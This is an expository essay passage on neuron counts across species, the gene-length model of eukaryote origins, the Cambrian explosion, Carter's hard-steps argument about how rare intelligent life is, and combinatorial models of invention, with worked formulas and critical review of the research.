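Brain mass is also a crude measure, because neurons vary in size and in how densely they are packed. In the 2000s the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count neurons. She dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stains the nuclei that belong to neurons, and counts a sample.

Rodent and primate brains follow different scaling rules. With ten times as many neurons, a rodent brain is about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons also get larger, while a primate brain is only about 11 times as heavy. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion, would weigh about 35 kilograms. Humans fit the primate rule well, so Herculano-Houzel describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain.

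This is better evidence for a second scaling law than Sutskever's chart, because here the exponent does differ. But the difference arose early in primate evolution, tens of millions of years before the hominids, and macaques and marmosets share it.

Parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, according to a 2016 study of 28 bird species by Seweryn Olkowicz, Pavel Němec and colleagues. The last column of the table below gives the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex or, for birds, in the pallium, the corresponding part of the forebrain.

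| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 1.9 billion |
| Capybara | 76 g | 0.3 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 1.7 billion |
| Human (four men) | 1,500 g | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 5.6 billion |

The elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement.

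It is harder to say how well these counts track intelligence, because few tests suit many species. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published results for 36 species on two tests of self-control. In one, the animal has to get food from a transparent tube by going round to an open end instead of reaching straight for it. Absolute brain size predicted the scores better than brain size relative to the body. Two years later Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the tube test to ravens, whose brains are a small fraction of the size of great apes' brains. The ravens succeeded every time, matching the apes. Neuron counts only partly explain this result, since a chimpanzee's cortex has several times as many neurons as a raven's pallium. The test can't show which species is more capable when both get perfect scores, and familiarity with transparent barriers can also raise an animal's score.

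Another group, using a different counting method, estimated 37 billion neurons in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human figure and far more than Herculano-Houzel's scaling rules predict. If the estimate is right, neuron number alone can't be what separates humans from other animals. So the counts seem useful for explaining why a crow can compete with a monkey, but much less useful for ranking every animal on one scale.

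### How often complex cognition evolved

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. How far crows and parrots count as an independent case of intelligence evolving depends on whether birds and mammals inherited the circuits behind their more complex behaviour from that ancestor or evolved them separately.

Birds and mammals seem to have evolved an important part of the circuitry separately, from a common set of components, according to research published in *Science* in 2025. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues traced when and where neurons form in chicken, mouse and gecko embryos. Adult birds and mammals have similar sensory pathways, but the neurons in these pathways form at different times and places in the embryo, under the control of different genes. In a companion study, Bastienne Zaremba, Henrik Kaessmann and colleagues compared the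 cell types of the chicken pallium with those of other vertebrates. The inhibitory neurons, which dampen activity, had changed little, while many of the excitatory ones had diverged.

The octopus is a more independent case, because its last common ancestor with vertebrates lived well over 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have about 500 million neurons, most of them in the arms, and can solve puzzles, find their way through mazes and open jars. Their abilities make it unlikely that complex cognition depends on a rare feature that birds and mammals inherited from a common vertebrate ancestor. But octopuses and vertebrates both inherited neurons, so this comparison can't be used to estimate how likely nerve cells were to evolve.

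This evidence makes it reasonable to expect flexible problem-solving to evolve again in a world full of active animals with nervous systems. It doesn't support the same expectation for technology, because the several hominids that made stone tools and used fire were close relatives and so count as one origin.

Other intelligent animals each seem to lack something different that technology requires. Octopuses have capable arms, but most live only a year or two and die around the time their eggs hatch, so the young can't learn from their parents. Dolphins live long social lives, but they have no hands and can't make fire underwater. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, but they have only a beak to work with and a brain of a few grams. These explanations suggest that technology needs a combination of manipulation, long life, social learning and suitable surroundings, each of which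 has arisen several times on its own. The citrate-using bacteria also needed a combination of mutations. But such explanations are easy to invent afterwards, and if octopuses had developed technology, we would have an equally plausible account of why primates never did.

We can also infer little from one case about how often species with advanced technology evolve. Humans have had such technology for a few centuries, too short a time for a second species to evolve it, and we now control much of the habitat where one might arise. The lack of a second case is therefore consistent with such species evolving almost never or every few hundred million years.

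### Gene length and the origin of complex cells

A phase transition may have occurred much earlier in evolution, at the origin of eukaryotes. These organisms include animals, plants and fungi and, unlike bacteria and archaea, have cells with a nucleus. The eukaryotic cell probably arose when an archaeon took in a bacterium that became the mitochondrion. Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025) argue in *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* that the eukaryotic cell appeared when gene length reached a critical value. They claim to predict both that length and the date when the cell appeared.

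They began with the lengths of nearly 150 million genes from 33,627 genomes. Within almost every species these follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the lengths form a bell curve. Repeated multiplication by random factors produces this shape, so they modelled evolution as a process that picks a gene at random and multiplies its length by a random number ζ, close to 1 on average. Duplication of part of a gene would have roughly this effect. Mean length L then grows exponentially:

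L(t) = L₀ × exp((⟨ζ⟩ − 1)t)

where t is the time in millions of years since the last common ancestor of all life, L₀ is that ancestor's mean gene length and ⟨ζ⟩ is the average of ζ. Their estimates are 554 base pairs (letters of DNA) for L₀ and 1.00101 for ⟨ζ⟩.

The model also predicts a power law between the mean and the variance, which they found across all the genomes:

variance = 0.0159 × L^2.511

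Doubling the mean gene length multiplies the variance by 5.7. The relation is scale-invariant, so the exponent is the same for short and long genes. For zebrafish genes, which average 31,084 base pairs, the relation predicts a standard deviation of about 55,000, and the measured value is 51,637. Muro and colleagues conclude that the same growth process has operated from bacteria to vertebrates.

Proteins behave differently. Three base pairs encode one amino acid, so a gene with no other content is three times as long as its protein. In the 6,519 species with suitable data on both, this held up to a mean gene length of about 1,500 base pairs. Beyond that, average protein length levelled off near 500 amino acids while genes kept getting longer. The extra length consists mostly of introns, stretches that the cell cuts out before it makes the protein. If proteins stop growing at a gene length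 L꜀ of 1,500, the noncoding share ρ is

ρ = 0 when L ≤ L꜀
ρ = 1 − L꜀/L when L > L꜀

When the average gene is 3,000 base pairs long, half of it is noncoding, and at the human average of 68,287, about 98% is. Muro and colleagues describe this as a second-order, or continuous, phase transition because ρ rises continuously from zero with a sharp bend at L꜀.

They call the transition "algorithmic" by analogy with computer search problems that are easy at first, become very hard near a critical point and then get easier again. Evolution, they argue, could improve the control of genes by finding longer proteins until there were too many possible sequences for the search to be practical. Introns offered a way around this limit, because a cell can splice one gene in several ways to make several proteins. They measured difficulty as τ = t/L, the evolutionary time per base pair. It peaks when L reaches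 1,506 base pairs, which is e (about 2.718) times L₀. The growth formula places this peak about a billion years after the common ancestor, or 2.6 billion years ago, within the range of 2.9 to 2.3 billion years that they cite for the origin of eukaryotes.

### Whether the transition was real

The plateau in protein length is a solid result, and Muro and colleagues cite earlier research that also found very similar protein lengths across species. *Beyond gene length* (2026) takes the plateau as established and shows, across 2,683 genomes, that the number of exons (the pieces of a gene left after the cell removes the introns) keeps rising after protein length levels off, then saturates at about ten per gene. A simple model of random splitting reproduces this pattern, and the key factor in the model is the minimum exon length.

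The argument for an algorithmic phase transition is much weaker. The peak in difficulty doesn't require a search, because any quantity that grows exponentially has its highest ratio of age to size at e times its starting value. A savings account that opens with £554 reaches this point at £1,506, whatever the interest rate. The agreement with the observed 1,500 is still striking, but it depends on L₀, the gene length of an organism that nobody can examine. In computer science, the easy–hard–easy pattern also usually appears when researchers add constraints to a problem of fixed size, whereas making a problem larger at the critical point makes it even harder.

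The formula for ρ has a similar weakness. Once average protein length stops growing at 500 amino acids, the formula follows by subtraction, so its sharp bend adds no evidence beyond the plateau. Muro and colleagues also note that species differ most in ρ near 1,500 base pairs, and compare this to the large fluctuations of a physical system close to its critical point. Arithmetic alone would produce much of this peak in variation, because a difference of 100 amino acids in average protein length changes ρ by 0.2 when genes average 1,500 base pairs, but by only 0.004 at human gene lengths. Bacteria and archaea have hardly any introns, so their values of ρ stay near zero.

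Muro and colleagues mention research with a more ordinary explanation for the plateau, which attributes the upper limit on protein length to the resources needed to make proteins and the speed at which they fold. Evolution can also build long proteins by joining and duplicating working parts, so it does not have to search all possible sequences. One example is titin, a human muscle protein of about 34,000 amino acids.

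A deeper problem is that every genome in the study comes from a recent organism. To build a history from them, Muro and colleagues dated each group by when its lineage separated from ours. They placed birds at 319 million years ago, for instance, although the genes are those of living birds. They placed bacteria near the beginning, although living bacteria have been evolving for as long as we have. If the growth formula applied to every lineage, genes today would average about 21,000 base pairs, but *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends* (2026) takes about 1,000 as typical for a bacterium or archaeon. The barrier at 1,500 base pairs would not explain this difference, because bacterial genes stopped growing well short of it.

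The second paper plots the number of genes against genome length and finds a slope of 0.96 in bacteria and archaea but only 0.32 in eukaryotes, so doubling the genome brings 95% more genes in the first group and 25% more in the second. This is a clear difference between two kinds of living cell. But like the first paper, it then adds a time scale to the data, as if simple organisms alive today were early ones.

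Muro and colleagues acknowledge that they are inferring the course of evolution from its survivors, a "photo finish". A gap between two groups of survivors can mean that evolution jumped, or that it moved gradually and the intermediate forms died out. Koonin (2007) notes in *The Biological Big Bang model for the major transitions in evolution* that biologists usually explain missing intermediates by rapid branching and the later loss of genetic evidence, but he proposes a different model.

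Attempts to date the steps have led to another dispute. Kay and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, concluded that many of the gene duplications behind eukaryotic features happened in the archaeal lineage before the mitochondrion's ancestor split from its closest known relatives, which suggests that eukaryotes were assembled in stages. Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, objects that the arrival of the mitochondrion would have released damaging forms of oxygen and greatly increased the host's mutation rate, so a short burst of change could look like a long history. Commenting on a study that pointed to gradual acquisition of genes from several kinds of bacteria, Muro has since said that he still believes the genetic transition was abrupt. The date is also uncertain. Holly Betts and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the last common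 ancestor of living eukaryotes lived less than 1.84 billion years ago, well after the range that Muro and colleagues use.

Published criticism that names the gene-length study is hard to find. In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, the evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch (2025) attacked a general practice among physicists, chemists and geologists of announcing new principles of evolution that biologists had supposedly missed for over a century. He had long before proposed a rival explanation for introns. Selection removes even slightly harmful DNA from very large populations, such as those of most bacteria, but chance can preserve it in small ones, so introns can accumulate without any crisis in the search for proteins. Muro and colleagues accept that chance matters and present their work as a complement to this theory, which they say doesn't predict a critical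 length.

Reconstructions by Koonin and others, based on the positions of introns in living eukaryotes, indicate that the last common ancestor of eukaryotes already had many introns, and that lineages such as the one leading to baker's yeast later lost most of theirs. If so, some of the species now close to 1,500 base pairs reached that point as their genes became shorter, and they can't be used to infer how quickly the first eukaryotes crossed it as their genes grew longer.

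## The Cambrian explosion and the timing of rare evolutionary steps

Palaeontologists can date the rise of animals more directly than that of complex cells, because animals left fossils, while the genomes of living species are a poor guide to how quickly complex cells first appeared. Most major animal groups first appear in rocks from a short part of the Cambrian period, which began about 539 million years ago. People who think intelligence emerges predictably cite this Cambrian explosion as a case of self-reinforcing growth. Others point to the three billion years of mostly microscopic life before it and ask whether Earth was just lucky.

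### What the fossils show

| Million years ago | Fossils |
|---|---|
| 574 | First large, soft-bodied organisms of the Ediacaran period |
| 558 | *Dickinsonia*, a flat, ribbed oval |
| 550 | *Cloudina*, which lived in mineral tubes |
| 539 | More complex burrows, which mark the start of the Cambrian |
| 521 | First trilobites |
| 518 | The Chengjiang fossils from China, with many arthropods and early relatives of vertebrates |

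About 20 million years separate the first complex burrows from the Chengjiang animals. That is less than half a percent of Earth's history, but animals that breed once a year would go through 20 million generations in that time, over 300 times as many as Lenski's first 60,000 generations of bacteria.

The Cambrian explosion looks more sudden than it was because shells fossilise far better than soft tissue. The fossil record therefore improved when animals began to make shells. But burrows, which don't depend on shells, also became more varied in the early Cambrian, so the animals really were changing.

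Ediacaran organisms preceded the Cambrian explosion and look so unlike later animals that researchers long disputed what they were. In 2018 Ilya Bobrovskiy and colleagues found traces of cholesterol, which animals typically produce, in fossils of *Dickinsonia*, so at least some Ediacaran organisms were probably animals.

Molecular clocks put the origin of animals earlier still. Researchers count the genetic differences between two living groups and divide by the rate at which differences build up, estimated from lineages with well-dated fossils. Mario dos Reis and colleagues concluded in 2015 that the last common ancestor of living animals lived between 833 and 650 million years ago, at least 75 million years before the first large Ediacaran fossils. The earliest animals may have been too small and soft to leave fossils.

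The molecular-clock dates may also be too early. In 2013, Michael Lee and colleagues estimated that arthropod genes changed about 5.5 times as fast during the Cambrian explosion as afterwards, and arthropod bodies about four times as fast. Anyone who assumed the later genetic rate would mistake 20 million years of change at the faster rate for 110 million. In 2024, Emily Carlisle and colleagues used revised fossil dates to estimate that the common ancestor of animals lived only about 600 million years ago, which removes much of the gap. On either estimate, animals existed for tens of millions of years before the explosion.

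### Proposed causes

Oxygen is the oldest explanation for the Cambrian explosion. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, put the minimum oxygen level that animals need at around 0.1–1% of today's. The atmosphere passed this threshold hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils according to some reconstructions, but only near when animals originated according to others. Oxygen did not settle near its modern level until 420 to 400 million years ago, long after the explosion. Animals could not have evolved without oxygen, but no agreed threshold coincides with the explosion.

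An oxygen threshold for predators might fit better. In 2013 Erik Sperling and colleagues compared communities of seafloor worms living today at different oxygen levels and found fewer carnivores where oxygen was low. A moderate rise in oxygen could therefore have let animals start hunting one another, and hunting can reinforce itself, because better-defended prey favour better predators, which favour still better defences. Some *Cloudina* tubes already have holes that look like the work of a predator. In 2025 Russell Bicknell and colleagues described small shells from South Australia, about 517 million years old, that became thicker over time as drill holes in them became more common. This is direct evidence of an arms race, though it comes from only one species and dates from when the explosion was well under way.

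Changes in gene regulation are a third candidate explanation. Animals as different as flies and mice use related genes to lay out their bodies, and sea anemones have many of the same genes. Their common ancestor, which lived before the Cambrian, must have had them too. These genes probably made the explosion possible, but something else must explain why it happened later.

The animals also changed their surroundings. Burrowers broke up the microbial mats that covered the Ediacaran seafloor and carried oxygen into the mud, destroying some habitats and creating others. However, Lidya Tarhan and colleagues reported in 2015 that animals mixed the sediment only shallowly for about another 120 million years, which limits how much this feedback could have contributed to the explosion at the start.

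Oxygen and genes mainly explain why the explosion didn't happen earlier, while predation and changed habitats explain why it happened quickly once it began. These causes are compatible, so they are hard to separate. For example, many lineages evolved shells at about the same time, which fits either a shared rise in oxygen or a shared threat from predators. Because all these lineages lived in connected oceans, their changes also count as one explosion rather than many independent ones.

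### A small network with many body patterns

Kauffman, whose model of autocatalytic sets has a threshold, also looked for one in the development of bodies. In *Adaptive walks in a gene network model of morphogenesis* (2003), Solé, Fernández and Kauffman simulated embryos made of a row of 15 cells. Every cell has the same few genes, each either on or off. Some genes act only inside their own cell, while others, the "hormones", signal to neighboring cells. At each step, a gene switches on if its positive and negative inputs add up to more than zero. Development begins with one active gene in the first cell and has to settle into a stable pattern.

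Populations of 500 embryos evolved for 15,000 generations. In each generation, the program made one random change to the wiring of each embryo's network and kept the change if the embryo had at least as many cell types as before.

Populations with three ordinary genes and one hormone found only a small set of patterns, mostly simple gradients and stripes. Those with two ordinary genes and two hormones found 239. Both networks have four genes in all, so the second signal between cells made the difference. New patterns appeared more slowly over time. Their total grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, so about as many appeared between generations 1,000 and 10,000 as between 100 and 1,000.

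Solé and colleagues see the same slowdown in the fossil record. The phyla, which have the most distinct body plans, appeared early, and later evolution mostly produced new families and genera within them. Even the Permian extinction, which killed perhaps 95% of species, did not lead to new phyla. They think this is because changes to early development have large effects, which almost always make bodies worse once they work fairly well.

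The model supports the idea of a jump. A modest change in gene regulation can open up a large repertoire of forms, so the explosion need not have required a long series of improbable mutations. But the model does not test whether the jump was self-reinforcing. Nothing in it speeds up as patterns accumulate, and its embryos do not prey on one another or change their surroundings. The researchers acknowledge that they left out ecology. They also fixed the number of genes in each run and rewarded cell types directly, so they did not show that evolution would cross the threshold unaided, or when it would do so. If the main body-building genes are older than the Cambrian, real animals may have crossed that threshold long before the explosion.

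### Carter's hard steps

Life had existed for about three billion years before the Cambrian explosion, and humans took another half a billion to appear. In 1983 Brandon Carter argued that this late arrival suggests how improbable we are. How long evolution typically takes to produce intelligent observers depends on biology, while how long a planet stays habitable depends largely on its star. If the two are unrelated, one is probably much longer than the other. If evolution typically took far less time than Earth stays habitable, we would expect to have appeared early in Earth's history, but we appeared late. Carter concluded that evolution typically takes far longer to produce observers than planets stay habitable, so most habitable planets never produce them.

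His model assumes that observers require n hard steps in a fixed order. Step i happens at random at a low rate λᵢ, so on average it would take 1/λᵢ years, much longer than the habitable window T. The chance that a single step happens within the window is then about λᵢT. For all n steps, we multiply these chances and divide by n!, the number of orders in which the steps could fall, because only one order is right:

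P ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × Tⁿ / n!

The chance of success is therefore proportional to Tⁿ. With four hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 16 times as likely to succeed.

Now consider only the planets where every step happened. Because the rates are low and constant, no part of the window is more likely than another, and the dates of the steps are like n dates picked at random from the window and then put in order. These dates divide the window into n + 1 intervals. By symmetry, the intervals all have the same average length, T/(n + 1), so the k-th step happens on average at

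tₖ = kT/(n + 1)

This formula does not depend on the rates of the steps. Suppose one step takes 100 billion years on average, a second takes a trillion, and the window is 5 billion years. Only one planet in 8,000 completes both steps within the window. On those planets, the first step is completed at 1.7 billion years on average and the second at 3.3 billion, so each takes about 1.7 billion years even though the second is ten times as hard.

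We can use the formula to estimate n from our own date of arrival. If the window lasts 5 billion years and 1 billion remain, the last step came at 4 billion, so 5n/(n + 1) = 4 and n = 4. The estimate depends heavily on how much time is left:

| Billion years left | Total window | Best-fitting n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 |

Carter originally used the Sun's full lifetime of about 10 billion years and estimated one or two steps. Climate models later suggested that the brightening Sun would make Earth too hot in only about a billion years, so Carter raised the estimate to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). He added that two steps would be more likely if at least 2 billion years remained. More recent estimates of how much longer land plants can survive, which Mills and colleagues summarise, range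 from 1 to 1.9 billion years. This uncertainty about the future climate is enough to change the estimated number of steps, n, from 4 to about 2.

Even if we knew the window exactly, the number of steps, n, would be uncertain, because we have only one history. The probability density for the last step occurring 80% of the way through the window is n × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1 when n is 1, about 2 when n is 4 or 5, and about 1 again when n is 12. Our date of arrival is therefore only about twice as probable with four steps as with one.

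The spacing of earlier steps could provide more evidence. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. According to Mills and colleagues, the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. These gaps are more regular than Carter's model usually produces, since gaps between random dates typically vary by nearly as much as their average length. They are therefore weaker support for the model than they first appear. Some researchers have also used even spacing to choose candidates, so the evenness isn't an independent test.

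### What one success can tell us

Lenski could say that citrate use was rare because he also saw the 11 populations that failed to evolve it. We can't make the same comparison for intelligence, because planets where a necessary step failed have no observers. Because of this observation selection effect, every observer will find that all the necessary steps succeeded on their own planet, whether one habitable planet in ten produces observers or one in a trillion. We can conclude from our existence that the chance isn't zero, but we can't learn much from it alone about how large the chance is.

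Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, used the dates of the steps to estimate how long each one takes on average. They chose the steps in advance and, before looking at the dates, gave equal weight to every power of ten from about five minutes to 10¹⁹ years. They then updated these weights using the fossil dates and corrected for the selection effect.

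In a version with three steps (life, complex cells and intelligence), the weight on rates that would give a planet like Earth more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence fell from 27% to 0.2%. The weight on rates that would give it less than one chance in a trillion rose from 49% to 94%.

The dates are strong evidence against fast steps, because a step that takes ten million years on average would hardly ever take a billion. But they can't exclude slow ones, because a step that needs 100 billion years on average and one that needs 10¹⁹ would produce the same dates on planets where the step happens in time. The estimate of how rare intelligence is therefore depends on how many very slow rates the researchers allowed at the start. They would have had to rule out average times above about 40 billion years to give even a tenth of the weight to rates with more than a 10% chance of intelligence.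 They consider that unreasonable, since nobody knows how improbable these steps were. That is fair, but it means the extreme figures partly reflect our ignorance of the biology.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also note that their result would be reversed under the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. The assumption favours fast rates because planets with fast rates produce far more observers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject it because it would also favour any bizarre theory on which enough observers exist, but philosophers have not settled whether to accept it.

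Life's early start gives somewhat better evidence, though only about the first step. Suppose the oldest sign of life dates from a time t after Earth became habitable. If life usually starts quickly, an early date is no surprise. If it usually starts slowly, its origin could fall anywhere in the window, and the chance that it falls before t is only t/T. The selection effect doubles that chance, because if intelligence is also slow to evolve, the planets with observers will tend to be those where life began early. The odds in favour of a quick start are therefore about

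T / (2t)

*An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) derives the full version of this result and finds odds of about 3 to 1 from undisputed microfossils and 9 to 1 from disputed traces of carbon. A newer estimate puts the last common ancestor of all living things at 4.2 billion years ago, about 200 million years after the oceans formed. Using this date and a window of 5.3 billion years, *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) finds odds of 13 to 1, above the conventional threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence. Kipping cautions that the date may not hold up and that planets with Earth's conditions could be rare.

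His calculation also treats everything between the first life and humans as one step. The 2 in the formula is the number of hard steps if the origin of life was one of them. If three hard steps had to follow the origin of life, rather than one, the same reasoning would give odds of T/(4t), or about 6.5 to 1. The more hard steps we assume, the less we can learn from life's early start about how easily life begins.

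Researchers still dispute the method. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, concluded that the answer depends mostly on assumptions made before seeing the data. Kipping tries to avoid this by comparing only two hypotheses. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) notes that his formula uses a time window that may extend into the future, whereas an earlier one stopped at the present. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) rejects the selection effect for life's origin, arguing that we should judge the probabilities as they stood before life began, when Earth was a typical planet of its kind. But we are considering Earth only because observers later evolved here, so it isn't a random sample of such planets.

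The 2020 analysis slightly favoured the view that intelligence is rare, at odds of 3 to 2. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues were nearly certain that it is rare, although both analyses used Earth's history.

### Waiting for the environment

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues think the history of oxygen provides one. They infer from the highest permanent settlements that humans need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. Open fires need about 88% of today's level. On this view, humans arrived late because Earth could not support them earlier, and each earlier evolutionary step likewise became possible only once its own required conditions were in place.

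They also question the main reason for thinking the candidate steps improbable, which is that each seems to have happened only once. Other lineages may have made the same change and died out. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this event as unique, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* took in another such bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over half a million species of land plants. If they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

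An evolutionary step can also look unique, however easy it was, because its first occurrence prevented later ones. The first cells may have eaten or outcompeted any new form of life before it became established, and photosynthesis later added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

These arguments weaken the case for hard steps more than they support easy ones. If incumbents would have suppressed any second origin, the lack of one is not evidence of how likely the first was. Oxygen levels also don't explain some of the delays. By the group's figures, complex cells have had enough oxygen since about 2.2 billion years ago, yet their oldest widely accepted fossils are only about 1.65 billion years old. Humans appeared some 400 million years after oxygen had reached the level they need. The oxygen itself came from photosynthesis, whose timing must have some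 other cause. Mills and colleagues suggest cooler oceans or more land, but researchers disagree about both. The group presents its account as a testable alternative and does not claim to have refuted Carter.

In the most direct reply so far, the Earth-system scientist Andrew Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts the delays and adds them to Carter's model. Suppose that after some steps the environment needs time to change before the next step becomes possible, and that these waits add up to Δ. The steps then have only T − Δ in which to happen, and the waits push back the date of the last one, which becomes

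tₙ = (nT + Δ)/(n + 1)

If the window is 5.7 billion years, humans arrived 80% of the way through it and there were no waits between steps, the estimated number of hard steps, n, is 4. Waits totalling 1.5 billion years reduce it to about 2.7. Watson suggests that two hard steps came before humans, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and the complex cell, and that each was followed by a long reshaping of the planet. For example, algae and fungi descended from the first complex cells may have spread onto land and sped up the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. That could have brought on the severe ice ages that preceded the rise of animals.

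Under Watson's formula, the number of hard steps, n, falls to 1 only if the waits total 3.4 billion years, more than half of the window. They could total that much if the environment controlled nearly every stage, as Mills and colleagues propose. But the planet's own changes would then have taken most of the time the Sun allows. If the two timescales are unrelated, that is the same kind of coincidence that Carter set out to explain.

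In 2021, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model with delays, in which land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates existed. Over 60% of the probability still fell on rates that give intelligence less than one chance in a trillion of evolving, compared with 60–82% in their ordinary two-step versions. A late start to the necessary conditions therefore makes fast steps more plausible but doesn't rule out very slow ones.

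### Observations that could separate the two accounts

Telescopes may provide the clearest test. If photosynthesis was a hard step, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be extremely rare, even on planets with life. If there were no hard steps, they should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Some processes produce oxygen without life, so Watson recommends looking for methane as well. The two gases react with each other, so both persist in quantity only if something keeps replacing them. Finding many planets with both gases would be evidence against photosynthesis being a hard step, but complex cells or human intelligence could still be hard steps. Signs of technology on several planets would be much stronger evidence against Carter's argument.

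Red dwarfs offer another test of the hard-steps model. These small, dim stars can shine for about a trillion years, roughly a hundred times as long as the Sun. Since the chance of success grows as Tⁿ, the model implies that their planets should produce far more observers than planets like ours, if conditions there are equally good. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰. If we are typical observers, it would then be very surprising that we orbit the Sun, so they predict that complex life can't survive around red dwarfs. Evidence that it can would be a serious problem for the model.

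On Earth, researchers can look for second origins of life and for evolutionary steps that followed soon after conditions allowed them. Finding life unrelated to ours, here or on Mars, would nearly rule out the idea that life's origin is extremely improbable, as long as it had not travelled from one planet to the other. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) reports that Emmanuelle Javaux has described Australian microfossils that resemble complex cells and are hundreds of millions of years older than previous finds of the same types. If she has identified them correctly, complex cells appeared much sooner after the rise of oxygen than previous finds suggested. That would support Mills and colleagues on this step, although a hard step can also happen early by luck.

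## Technological milestones and accelerating growth

The history of technology is much better dated than that of complex cells, and it also seems to show a long delay followed by sudden growth. Human ancestors made stone tools for more than two million years with hardly any change from one generation to the next, while world output now doubles in about two decades. One explanation is that inventions combine earlier inventions, as a wheelbarrow requires the wheel. When few inventions exist, there is little to combine, but each new one adds possible combinations, so invention accelerates.

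### Inventions as combinations

Kauffman, who also proposed the theory of autocatalytic sets, calls everything one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". *The TAP equation* (2022) expresses his theory of the adjacent possible (TAP) as

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ C(Mₜ, i), for i from 2 to Mₜ

Mₜ is the number of kinds of object at step t, and μ is the share of them that disappears at each step. C(Mₜ, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from Mₜ, and αᵢ is the share of those combinations that yield something new. αᵢ gets smaller as i grows, because combining many objects is harder than combining two.

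Suppose that one pair in 100 works, one triple in 1,000, and so on, so that αᵢ = 0.1ⁱ. Ten objects make 45 pairs, 120 triples and 210 groups of four, which contribute 0.45, 0.12 and 0.02 new objects. With larger groups included, the total is 0.59. For these values the sum simplifies to 1.1^M − 1 − 0.1M, which makes it easy to continue:

| Step | Objects if none disappear | Objects if 5% disappear at each step |
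|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 14 | 11 |
| 10 | 30 | 12 |
| 12 | 104 | 12 |
| 13 | 21,000 | 12 |
| 20 | | 18 |
| 25 | | 53 |
| 26 | | 194 |

At step 14, the middle column would reach a number with more than 870 digits, so the equation can't describe anything real for long after take-off. Small changes in the parameters greatly change when take-off happens. With a loss of 5% per step, the total passes 100 at step 26 instead of step 12. With a loss of 6%, ten objects lose 0.60 and gain 0.59, so the stock shrinks and never takes off. With 20 initial objects and no losses, the total passes 100 at step 4.

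In 2020, Mike Steel, Wim Hordijk and Kauffman studied a version in which objects appear and disappear at random, and derived the mean and variance of the time until the explosion. *Reaction Diffusion TAP* (2023) models the process across space, where innovation travels in waves and can die out.

The economist Roger Koppl and colleagues used the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) extends it to atoms, living species and tools, but claims only that it fits them "roughly". A rough fit is weak evidence because one can choose α, μ and the length of a step to put the take-off at almost any date. To predict the date, the equation would need values measured beforehand.

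The success rate may not be constant either. Gabora and Smith (2018) argue in *Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution* that combining ideas became much easier after two changes in the human mind. The first let people call up one memory from another without an outside prompt, and the second let them switch between focused and free-ranging thought. In their simulation of agents who invent and imitate, the second ability helped only agents who already had the first.

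### Inventions that happened more than once

If existing parts make an invention likely, several people should often arrive at it independently, and they do. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace each proposed natural selection, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent documents for the telephone on the same day in 1876.

Around 1960, Robert Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 cases of multiple discovery. Two people had made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51 and four in 17. The historian Derek de Solla Price noticed that these counts are close to what chance would produce. If discoverers pick at random from the available discoveries and each one is found once on average, then 179 doubles should come with about 60 triples and 15 quadruples. The same distribution implies that 37% of the available discoveries were missed in that period.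 Multiple discovery therefore shows that an invention becomes likely once its parts exist, but not that any particular invention had to be made at that time. The discoverers also read many of the same books, so their discoveries were not fully independent.

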